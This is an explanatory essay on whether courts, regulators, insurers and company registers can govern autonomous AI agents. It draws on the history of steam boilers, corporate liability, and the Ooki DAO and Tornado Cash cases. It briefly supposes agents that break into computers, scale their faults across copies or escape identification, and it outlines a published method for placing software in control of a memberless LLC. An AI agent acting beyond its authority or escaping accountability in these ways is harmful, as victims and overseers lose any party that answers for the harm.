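# Can existing institutions absorb autonomous AI agents as they absorbed earlier technologies?

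## What absorbing a technology means, and why AI agents might be different

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions toward a goal, using tools and accounts, with little step-by-step human direction. While a chatbot can suggest a flight, an agent with a browser and a credit card can also book it. The developer is the company that trains the underlying AI model, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. When an agent breaks a contract or enters a computer without permission, the rules that apply are mostly ones that legislatures and courts wrote for people and companies.

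In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026), a legal scholar and economist, uses a challenge from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, to show how much an agent might do. The agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To do this, Hadfield writes, it would have to research products, read up on consumer regulation (and comply with it or not), sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and set prices. It might also hire people. The agents on sale in mid-2025 could do far less. OpenAI's Operator could not buy groceries until the user typed in a name and card number, a step the industry was spending billions to remove.

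Steam boilers, business corporations, trading programs and cars each caused harm that existing law did not fit, and each eventually came under some mixture of liability, inspection, insurance, licensing and professional custom. Here, absorbing a technology means that existing institutions, with some changes, bring its harms under control while still doing their own jobs.

An institution, such as a court, agency, profession or market, is a lasting set of rules and customs that shapes how others behave, together with the people or bodies that enforce it. This definition is adapted from the economist Douglass North, who divided institutions into formal rules, such as statutes and property rights, and informal norms, such as customs and codes of conduct. North separated the rules from the organisations that act under them, but it helps to consider both together when judging absorption, because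 a safety rule without an inspector may restrain nobody. North also held that formal rules can change overnight while customs change slowly, which matters for any technology that spreads fast.

### How institutions restrain a technology

Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Usually they must pay only if they were negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they must pay even if they were careful. Suppose a precaution costing B would remove a probability p of a loss L. A firm that must pay for the whole loss gains by taking the precaution whenever B is less than p × L. But a firm whose total assets A are smaller than L can lose only A, so it gains only when B is less than p × A. For example, suppose a $50,000 precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. Without the precaution, a rich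 firm expects to pay $100,000, so it buys the precaution. A firm worth $1 million expects to pay only $10,000, so it does not. Liability deters the second firm too little because the firm cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

Insurance can partly fix this. If the law requires a small firm to carry insurance, an insurer's assets back the firm's promises. This gives the insurer a reason to charge careless customers more, demand safeguards or refuse to cover them. But an insurer that cannot observe how carefully its customers behave will charge the careful and the careless the same, and a customer with full cover may take less care than before. Insurers also need a record of past losses to set a price, and they need losses not to happen all at once.

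Licensing and inspection work before harm occurs. The state requires permission for an activity, checks the person or equipment, and can withdraw the permission. Hadfield traces this power to registration, because once a government keeps a list of those allowed to practise law or medicine, it can penalise people by striking them off. American law applies registration to objects too. Cars carry a unique identification number, and makers must register medical devices and pesticides with federal agencies. Licensing, inspection and registration all depend on a point of control, meaning a firm, office or piece of equipment that an activity must pass through and where an authority can enforce a rule.

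Professional norms are the standards that engineers, doctors or editors teach newcomers and hold one another to, often in far more detail than any statute. They can also influence the law. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), in a survey of elevator litigation, describes a 1905 treatise under which a builder's compliance with industry custom was evidence of due care but not conclusive proof of it. This limit is sensible because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a safety device, as an American judge observed in a 1932 case.

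Market reputation works without officials because customers and trading partners remember who cheated them and take their business elsewhere. Before the modern regulatory state, merchants kept records of past conduct and formed clubs that could exclude bad members. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) recounts this history to show how much private order depends on knowing whom one is dealing with. Reputation also depends on reliable records. The paper cites a model in which traders can manipulate their own records. In that model, cooperation always collapses when traders are long-lived, but sometimes survives when they last for an intermediate time.

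### Four tests

A technology can go on injuring people even when statutes, licences and insurance policies cover it. This reference therefore judges absorption by four tests of its own, listed below, and applies all four to each of the nine cases that follow.

1. Someone answers for the harm. A victim can find a person or organisation whom the law obliges to pay, repair or stop.
2. That party has the means and the motive to reduce it. A judgment-proof company lacks the motive, and a user with no control over how an agent works may lack the means.
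3. Rule-makers correct the rules faster than the harm grows. When a technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it, the gap that opens is the pacing problem.
4. The institution still does its own job. A court that kept up with a flood of AI-written filings by no longer reading them would have coped with the flood and stopped being much of a court.

The tests can conflict. A rule that officials revise every month may keep up with the technology but be impossible to plan around.

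### The case that institutions will cope

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument for absorption. They use "normal" to describe AI today, to forecast its future and to recommend how to treat it. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal.

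Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on a distinction between inventing AI methods, building products from them, and people changing how they work. Methods can advance greatly in months, but adoption takes longer because organisations have to learn what a tool is good for. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. The gains came only once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Where errors can do serious harm, safety limits the pace further. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. If the effects of AI arrive over decades, institutions will have that long to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a worldview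 and as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities.

The electricity example is about benefits, and harms may not follow the same timetable. A factory owner had to rebuild to profit from the electric motor, but an agent can break into the computers of a company that has not adopted agents itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks, like benefits, come mainly from deployment. That is true, but a few reckless deployers may be enough to harm many people who never chose to use the technology. Their essay also does not refute the case for ordinary regulation. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that its argument does not apply to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

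By late 2026 the position had moved to put more weight on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to go on improving quickly, but they still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace. They see institutions as a source of stability in a turbulent period, and argue that they "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". They criticise both those who wait for superintelligence to sweep every obstacle aside and those who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. For example, someone who says that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, hold up new cures has found the bottleneck, and ought then to ask whether trials could run faster. The 2025 essay saw no need for drastic policy intervention, so the new paper's claim that adapting will take dramatic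 institutional change is a good deal closer to the critics' view than the earlier slogan suggests.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a different argument for continuity. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that large models belong with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into a form that others can use, and that they are not intelligent agents in the making. A price condenses the conditions of production into a number, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) stress that every such summary loses information and that somebody usually profits from the loss. In nineteenth-century Chicago, broad grades of grain let buyers trade without inspecting each load, but they also let the owners of grain elevators mix poor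 grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a higher-priced grade, at the farmers' expense.

Societies tempered these earlier inventions, with libel law and peer review for print, and with deposit insurance and a securities regulator for markets. Farrell and colleagues add that these checks varied in effectiveness, needed constant revision and came about only through sustained effort by particular people. Their history therefore suggests that absorption is possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even if models are not agents, as Farrell and colleagues claim, an AI system's conduct either complies with the law or breaks it. On that ground, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats AI agents as subjects of law in practice, even though they are not legal persons.

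Dickinson, a law professor, makes the most confident case, arguing that old, general law (negligence, contract, fraud, property) already covers new machines and that statutes aimed at a particular technology tend to do damage. Dickinson says legislators cannot foresee how a technology will develop, the largest firms shape the rules meant to bind them, and agencies have become so burdened by procedure that a rule may be obsolete the day it takes effect. Dickinson wants lawmakers to default to general rules, admit how little they know, leave adaptation to the courts, and permit innovation until it does demonstrable harm.

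False statements by chatbots are one of Dickinson's test cases. Defamation law has never required that the defendant personally write the words. A company is liable on existing principles if it carelessly designs a machine that publishes a libel, or if it learns of the libel and leaves it up. Courts have begun to reason similarly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

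Dickinson concedes that fault can be hard to find. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle, the cause may be the code, the training data or an unforeseen interaction. Courts could then let victims rely on their own insurance, which pays the victim but gives the developer no reason to improve. They could impose strict liability. They could also presume carelessness from the accident itself, under an old doctrine that helped plaintiffs in the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning. Or they could adopt the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task.

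The elevator is Dickinson's main historical example, but it supports the article's argument less well than the article suggests. Courts did fit elevators into the ordinary law of care. But legislatures were passing special statutes in the same years, some of them silly (New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning) and some requiring safety clutches and automatic doors. So the history cannot show that courts alone would have been enough, and one case Dickinson cites suggests they would not have been. In 1895, nearly four decades after the first passenger elevator, a Wisconsin court threw out an injured person's claim against an elevator manufacturer because the two had no contract with each other. Strict liability for defective products came only in the middle of the twentieth century. General law did eventually adapt, but too slowly to pass the third test.

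Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) take the opposite view in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They argue that each time a government stretches a law written for another industry to cover a new technology, it takes a shortcut, and the resulting problems compound as they do with hasty patches in software. They want the US Congress to rebuild the foundations of regulation and create an expert agency.

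### The case that agents fall outside the rules

Hadfield rejects the "normal technology" label outright. Her objection concerns the little-noticed legal systems that identify people and companies. A lawsuit needs a defendant with a legal identity, a court with power over that defendant and an address where the papers can be delivered. Property and contracts, and therefore markets, depend on people being able to bring such lawsuits. States spent centuries building ways to identify people, from the surnames that the Qin dynasty imposed on its subjects to the modern company register. Hadfield and Koh observe that humans built these systems for humans, and that nothing comparable identified AI agents when they wrote.

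One reply is that an agent needs no identity of its own. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard American restatement of agency law, regards AI agents as tools that a developer makes and a user deploys. An "agent" in the technical sense is not a legal agent, who acts for another person with that person's authority. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses DeMott's analysis and concludes that a tool's capacity to operate by itself is legally irrelevant. This is a strong answer to the question of who ought to pay, but it doesn't help a supplier with a broken contract find out whose tool signed it, which is the difficulty Hadfield stresses.

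Identifying the user may not settle who is responsible either. Few legal systems hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control, and even strict product liability has exceptions for unforeseeable misuse. Under ordinary agency law, an employer is responsible for what an employee does within the authority the employer gave or appeared to give. Hadfield and Koh note that instructions to AI agents are becoming more general. If someone asks an agent for a million dollars, a judge could read the request as authorising almost anything or almost nothing. Two legal commentators reached similar conclusions in late 2026. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the most serious gaps concern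 model developers.

AI models are also harder to inspect than cars. A regulator can buy a car, crash it, and use published physics and engineering to help explain the result. Most knowledge about the leading AI models is held by the companies that make them, and an evaluator who tests a model over the internet may not be able to tell whether the developer has changed it since. Hadfield supports her argument with electricity, the other side's favourite example, noting that governments regulate the supply itself as well as the appliances that run on it.

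Hadfield's argument depends on agents coming to act for days at a time without their users, as developers intend. She thinks law can adapt to such agents, since it once made room for the corporation, another artificial actor, and she proposes that states register agents in a comparable way. She and Dickinson therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, since both expect existing institutions to continue with amendments. Dickinson would let judges make those amendments one dispute at a time, but Hadfield argues that the disputes will not reach a judge until legislators have made agents traceable.

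### Six features that might defeat absorption

The later cases examine whether the following features of AI agents remove conditions on which absorption has depended.

- Speed: an agent can take thousands of steps before a person notices the first, so the harm may be complete before any supervisor or court hears of it.
- Cheap copying: a deployer can run one agent or ten thousand from the same model. Copies share their faults, so, as Hadfield and Koh warn, their mistakes may pile up where those of many different people would tend to cancel out.
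- No assets and no fear of punishment: an agent owns nothing that a court could seize, and prison or disgrace gives it no reason to behave.
- Unstable identity: an operator can rename, retrain, split or delete an agent, and a record of its past conduct may then describe a system that no longer exists.
- Sheer volume: contracts, complaints and applications used to take effort, which kept their number down. Agents produce them for almost nothing.
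- Entry into the institutions that should restrain them: courts, agencies and insurers have begun to use AI for their own work, a development that some critics expect to degrade civic institutions and others fear as gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence without any single moment of takeover.

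## Steam boilers: from explosions to inspection, 1816 to 1915

American institutions took decades to make steam boilers safe, even though boilers, unlike AI agents, could not be copied for free or renamed to escape their record. The historian John Burke gave the standard account in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), in which mounting deaths on steamboats weakened the belief that owners' self-interest would protect the public and pressured Congress into its first safety regulation. In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux" (1994), the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi tested that account against new figures and found that steamboat boilers were becoming safer long before any effective law. Boilers are also a favourable example, because people tend to draw lessons from technologies that someone managed to control.

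### Why boilers burst

The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came on 9 June 1816, when a boiler on the *Washington* exploded near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded most of the crew, according to *The Future of an Explosion*, in Invention & Technology. Most later explosions also happened on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers.

A western boiler was a long iron cylinder full of water, with tubes called flues carrying hot gas through it. The water kept the flues from overheating, but it typically stood only an inch above them, and the pump that topped it up ran off the main engine. When a boat stopped at a landing, the pump stopped with the engine, but the crew kept the fire going so they could leave quickly. The water boiled down, and the exposed iron weakened until the steam tore it open. Explosions therefore clustered at or near docks.

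The people in charge of boilers had poor training and mixed motives. Some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008), a study of steamboat safety devices, describes owners who could not afford better iron and engineers who disabled safety valves to get extra power. The engineers wanted that power because a boat without enough of it in a swift current could hit the rocks and drown its passengers.

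### Public money for research

Experts disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water inside an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Others believed that cold water striking hot iron flashed into steam too fast for the boiler to hold. In 1830, after an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps 60 people near Memphis, the Treasury gave about $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. It was the first federal grant for private research.

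The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache led the work. His team built a small glass boiler, which let them watch the water, and a larger iron one. They found no hydrogen explosion. Injecting water into hot steam lowered the pressure, and the more water they added, the more it fell. They also burst test boilers by raising the pressure gradually, which disproved the river engineers' belief that only a sudden surge could burst a boiler. The team then tested the soft metal plugs that French law required, which were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated and either sound an alarm or let out steam. The plugs were unreliable because steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the metal. A second group measured how heat weakened iron and copper.

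In its 1836 and 1837 reports, the Institute recommended inspection, minimum standards and penalties. Few people who ran boilers read them. The separate edition of the explosion report ran to 500 copies, and the Patent Office did not print long extracts until 1849, in an edition of 10,000.

### The weak act of 1838

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. That July the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers. The act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months and to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", a phrase it did not define. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, but the owner paid each inspector $5 a visit. The act prescribed no test, and the inspector certified only whether, in his opinion, the boiler was sound. Langlois and colleagues write that many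 inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even a thorough visual inspection was nearly useless without a pressure test.

Congress put more weight on punishment after the event. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. In civil suits, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, a rule similar to one of the remedies Dickinson lists for self-driving cars. The rule made negligence easier to prove, but few victims sued, partly because of attitudes to lawsuits and partly because the typical steamboat owner was judgment-proof.

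### The act of 1852

The second act, which the U.S. Congress passed on 30 August 1852, replaced the inspector's opinion with a pressure test. Once a year, an inspector had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to a set pressure, which for high-pressure boilers was one and a half times the pressure allowed in service. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails such a test usually splits or leaks without a violent explosion.

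The act allowed a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, to run at 110 pounds per square inch (psi). Inspectors had to rate other high-pressure boilers by their strength relative to this standard. The stress in a cylinder's wall is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness, so a boiler twice as wide, made of the same quarter-inch iron, could carry only half the pressure.

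Congress also changed whom the inspector worked for. Owners now paid a yearly fee of $20 to $35 to the customs collector, the government paid inspectors a salary, and an inspector who took any other payment lost the job. A collector could not license a passenger steamer without proof that it complied. Inspectors examined engineers and pilots, licensed them for a year at a time and could revoke a licence for negligence. Collectors circulated the names of people whom inspectors had refused, to keep them from getting licences at other ports. Boats had to keep water flowing into the boiler even when stopped. Nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year to set rules, and gathered evidence on the causes of explosions for the Treasury to report to Congress.

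Enforcement was uneven. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained in 1853 that the inspectors were too few and had been "too free and easy" with owners. Bernhardt found that crews usually ran their boilers at 175 to 200 psi, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could keep crews to 170. The Treasury also backed a poor device, an alarm built around soft metal, and had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers called it a humbug and drove it out of use by the early 1860s.

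### How much the law achieved

Langlois and colleagues give yearly explosion and death rates for the western rivers and estimate the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Multiplying the rates by the distances gives these approximate totals.

| Years | Federal law | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | None for most of the period | 90 | 940 | 67 | 0.26 |
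| 1839–52 | Act of 1838 | 151 | 1,560 | 111 | 0.09 |
| 1853–60 | Act of 1852 | 47 | 580 | 72 | 0.03 |

Before 1852 the yearly death toll rose even though each journey became safer, because traffic grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852. Burke could therefore see the system as failing, while Langlois and colleagues could see it as improving.

The risk per mile fell after 1838 too, but in a statistical model that allows for the existing trend, the first act has no effect and the second has a large one. The model predicts the explosion rate from the passage of time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. After 1852, the actual rate was about 65% lower than these factors would predict. If the earlier pattern had continued, there would have been about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860 instead of 47. The gap narrowed over those years, with the predicted rate more than four times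 the actual one in 1853 and less than twice the actual one in 1860. The old trend accounts for roughly a third of the fall in explosions per mile between the eight years before 1853 and the period 1853–60, and whatever changed after 1852 accounts for the rest.

The law does not account for all of that remainder. Around 1850 owners were adopting wrought-iron boiler ends, glass water gauges and a separate pump that fed the boiler while the boat was stopped. The act required some of the same improvements, so it probably made the slower owners adopt them too. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. But their model contains no measure of research, and they think the pressure tests were a likely cause of the drop after 1852.

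The averages also conceal the worst case, the explosion of the *Sultana* on the Mississippi in 1865. Estimates of the death toll range from 1,500 to more than 1,800, about as many as died in all the western explosions from 1845 to 1860. The boat's certificate allowed 376 passengers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The 1852 act had covered only passenger boats, and in 1871 the U.S. Congress extended inspection to steam vessels in general.

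### Factory boilers and the Hartford company

The steamboat acts did not cover factories. In March 1854 a boiler exploded at the Fales & Gray railway-car works in Hartford, Connecticut, and killed 16 workers (*Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital*). Three years later some young businessmen in the city formed a club to discuss practical science, and boilers became a favourite subject. Several of them founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB, in June 1866. According to the company's own history, they reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer and insurance would give everyone a reason to inspect them well. The company had to pay for what its inspectors missed, whereas an inspector under the 1838 act earned $5 whether or not the boiler later burst.

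The Hartford company was the first of its kind in America, though British firms had tried the idea earlier. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of the business in America, describes how it worked. In the early years a small plant with two boilers might pay $40 a year for $4,000 of cover. Insurers spent about half of all premium income on inspection. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. They found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Insurers now deciding whether to cover AI agents face a similar choice between only pricing the danger and also spending money to reduce it.

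But an insurer could inspect only its customers' boilers. Hartford recorded 170 explosions across the country in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555 (*Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, Scientific American). Sawmills and other woodworking plants had the most. Fitch blamed the frequent accidents in such mills partly on poor care. Railways left most of their locomotives uninsured, and these exploded often until a federal commission took control of their design and inspection. Fitch saw a noticeable fall in locomotive explosions in the year or two after that.

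Meanwhile, typical boiler pressure rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). More than 2,000 boilers exploded in ASME's first decade. Without a count of the boilers in use, we cannot tell from these figures whether the average boiler was becoming safer.

### The engineers' code

In March 1905 an old boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, was standing in for a newer one during maintenance when it exploded and shot up through three floors and the roof. The explosion and fire killed 58 people and injured 117. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a Hartford manager who saw no sign of carelessness and blamed the explosion on a defect "that was impossible to discover".

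Inspectors could not reliably find some defects. Many old boilers had lap seams, in which overlapping plates are riveted together. Cracks can grow inside such a seam for decades. According to Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, the only reliable ways to find them are X-rays and cutting into the seam. More frequent inspections would not have helped much, so the remedy was to change the design or to retire old boilers before the cracks had time to grow.

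Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, passed a statute in 1907 and published the board's rules the next year. Ahern credits ASME with overcoming manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". ASME then wrote a national code, using volunteers who included makers and users of boilers. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 small pages and covered design, construction, inspection and testing.

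ASME could set standards for building sound boilers but could not enforce them. States had the power to compel builders, but they needed the engineers' knowledge to write good rules. Insurers inspected boilers, kept a growing record of what went wrong, and stood to lose money if they stopped inspecting.

The evidence that the code saved lives is weaker than the evidence that the act of 1852 did. ASME says the code contributed significantly to public safety, but ASME wrote it. A fair test would compare deaths per boiler before and after each state adopted the code. Britain's experience suggests that safety did not always require compulsion. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) explains that Britain never brought boilers on land under regular state inspection, yet Fitch thought boiler casualties were higher in America, partly because of American haste.

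### Boilers and the four tests

From 1838 the law held someone responsible for an explosion, so steamboats formally passed the first test. They failed the second because owners typically could not pay damages. The act of 1852 addressed this by requiring owners to have permission to sail and engineers to have a licence to work, both of which could be lost before any accident happened. In insured factories, the insurer had substantial assets at stake and now had a reason to look for faults.

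On the third test, steamboats took 36 years to get from the first deadly explosion to a rule that worked. Estimates of deaths nationwide up to 1848 range from 2,221, a corrected count that Bernhardt reports, to 3,270, an older figure by the historian Louis Hunter. Explosions on the western rivers killed about 770 more people in the next four years, bringing the toll to between 3,000 and 4,000. Factories waited longer for the ASME code, which came 61 years after the Fales & Gray explosion and 99 years after the *Washington*. At the 1880 rate, explosions would have killed about 9,000 people between 1880 and 1915, but the rate varied, so this is only a rough guide. Rule-makers had the advantage that boilers changed slowly. The western steamboat engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, so in 1852 Congress was regulating a machine that engineers already knew well.

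Steamboat inspectors came closest to failing the fourth test. When they let crews run boilers well above the permitted pressure, their certificates no longer meant what they were supposed to under the act. Yet explosions fell much faster under these inspectors than they would have on the earlier trend, so the inspectors were still doing a good part of their job.

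## Corporations, ownerless software and proposals to register AI agents

Steamboat law could always hold a person responsible, because every boiler had an owner and someone who tended the fire. Business corporations were a harder case because they own property, sign contracts and commit wrongs in their own names, and a corporation remains the same company in law after all its founders, managers and shareholders have gone. Legislatures and courts took about a century to work out how to hold them accountable, and most proposals for governing AI agents borrow from the methods they devised.

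### How companies became answerable

Before the nineteenth century, a company usually needed a royal charter or a special act of the legislature to become a legal person. In 1811 New York let the founders of manufacturing companies file a certificate with the state instead, and every American state now keeps a company register. Hadfield explains that a company's entry gives the address needed for a lawsuit and names an agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company. Someone whose warehouse a company has flooded can therefore sue without first tracking down its shareholders.

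The register does not have to show who those owners are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware requires the founders of a limited liability company (LLC) to give little more than the registered agent's name and address. A federal law was meant to make most companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

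A company's property belongs to the company, not to its shareholders. A court can seize it to pay a judgment against the company without working out each shareholder's part, and the shareholders' personal creditors cannot take it first. The company can also be liable for an employee's act even when nobody can identify the employee.

Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be human and gives them duties of loyalty and care. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues extend this line of cases to AI agents, arguing that directors ought to know about the harm agents may do, even when staff use them without the company's approval.

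Courts can sometimes make the owners pay as well, a step called piercing the corporate veil. They may do this when the owners gave the company too little money to meet its likely debts, mixed its money with their own, or used the company to hide a fraud. A manager who personally commits a wrong is also liable for it, whether or not the company pays.

Criminal law took longest to adapt. A company cannot go to prison, and many nineteenth-century lawyers thought it could not commit a crime either, because it had no mind. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railway's managers had paid secret rebates to sugar shippers, which federal law prohibited, and the court upheld a $108,000 fine on the railway itself. It treated the managers' acts and intentions as the company's own. The court reasoned that corporations by then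 handled most business, and that immunity would have removed the only effective means of controlling them.

### What outsiders paid for the corporate form

Under limited liability, an investor who puts $100 into a company can lose at most that $100. This encourages people to invest, but it moves some losses to outsiders. A bank that lends to the company can protect itself by charging more interest or demanding collateral, but a pedestrian hit by the company's taxi had no chance to negotiate terms beforehand.

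*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how far owners can use companies to limit their own liability. Carlton had divided a taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. An injured pedestrian argued that the companies were really one business and that Carlton should pay. New York's highest court refused to let the claim against Carlton proceed on those facts alone. It said the legislature should raise the compulsory insurance if it was too low.

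Companies also gained influence over the rules that bind them. An American company can choose which state's law governs its internal affairs, wherever it does business. New Jersey loosened its company law in the late nineteenth century and attracted many of the country's largest firms, along with their fees. When it tightened the law in 1913, firms moved to Delaware, which had copied the looser version. Companies can also spend money on politics. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend independently on elections.

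### Ooki DAO, a defendant with no address

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members hold digital tokens and use them to vote. Its rules run as software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Ooki DAO controlled a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Its founders ran the platform through an ordinary company until 2021, when they handed control to the token holders. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform.

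The DAO had no registered agent, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through a help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this method after having the agency also serve the two founders, who still held tokens. He ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people who share a common purpose and can be sued together even though they never registered.

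Nobody appeared in court to defend the Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who did so would have identified themselves as a member, and might then have owed the DAO's debts personally. In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not respond. He permanently banned the DAO from trading and imposed a penalty of $643,542, the statutory maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations.

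According to a CFTC statement (2023), the court's order also covered companies that provided the DAO with web hosting or domain names. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) notes that closing the website could be the only way to give the injunction any effect. The court could therefore enforce its order through ordinary companies with addresses, even though it could not be sure of reaching the DAO. Because nobody contested the case, it is weak evidence of how a court would rule if a DAO defended itself.

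The case also shows why a group might want to register. Members of an unregistered group may be personally liable for its debts, while members of an LLC generally are not. But the risk of personal liability gives members a reason to register only if a claimant can identify them.

### Tornado Cash and the prosecution of its developer

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that execute when someone sends them an instruction. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change some of these programs. In August 2022 the U.S. Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued the department.

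The sanctions statute lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person or entity has an interest. According to the law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a district court accepted that Tornado Cash was an entity, that its smart contracts were property, and that its DAO had an interest in the contracts because it earned money from them. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in November 2024. It held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them, and even their creators could not control them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

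This ruling is narrow. It interprets the word "property" in one statute, which Congress could amend, and it concerns only the programs that nobody could change. Most AI agents differ from those programs because a capable model needs expensive computers for every step it takes, and someone owns those computers and can switch them off. *Van Loon* is therefore most useful as a warning about what happens when software has no such owner.

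Prosecutors instead charged Roman Storm, one of the developers, with conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and to evade sanctions. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trials Mixed Verdict* (2025) identifies the main question as whether the creators of privacy software can be criminally liable for what strangers do with it. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two.

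At a hearing in April 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked a prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was itself a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Fights for Acquittal in Court*. The defence argued that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that a retrial on the two undecided charges will start on 26 April 2027 at the earliest, and that Storm's motion for acquittal is still pending.

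If courts adopt the prosecutor's distinction, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and then does nothing more might be able to say that it only created the model, whereas a developer that serves a model from its own computers maintains it every day.

### A company with no members

Tornado Cash's programs had no owner and no legal personality. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that software could obtain legal personality through a four-step method under existing company law.

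1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's private constitution, which says that the LLC will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The member transfers money or other property to the LLC.
4. The member leaves, under a clause that lets the LLC continue without any members.

The program would then control an entity that can own property, make contracts and sue. Delaware's rule that directors must be human would not prevent this, because it applies to corporations, not LLCs. Some states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, but Bayern suggested ways around this, such as having two LLCs own each other.

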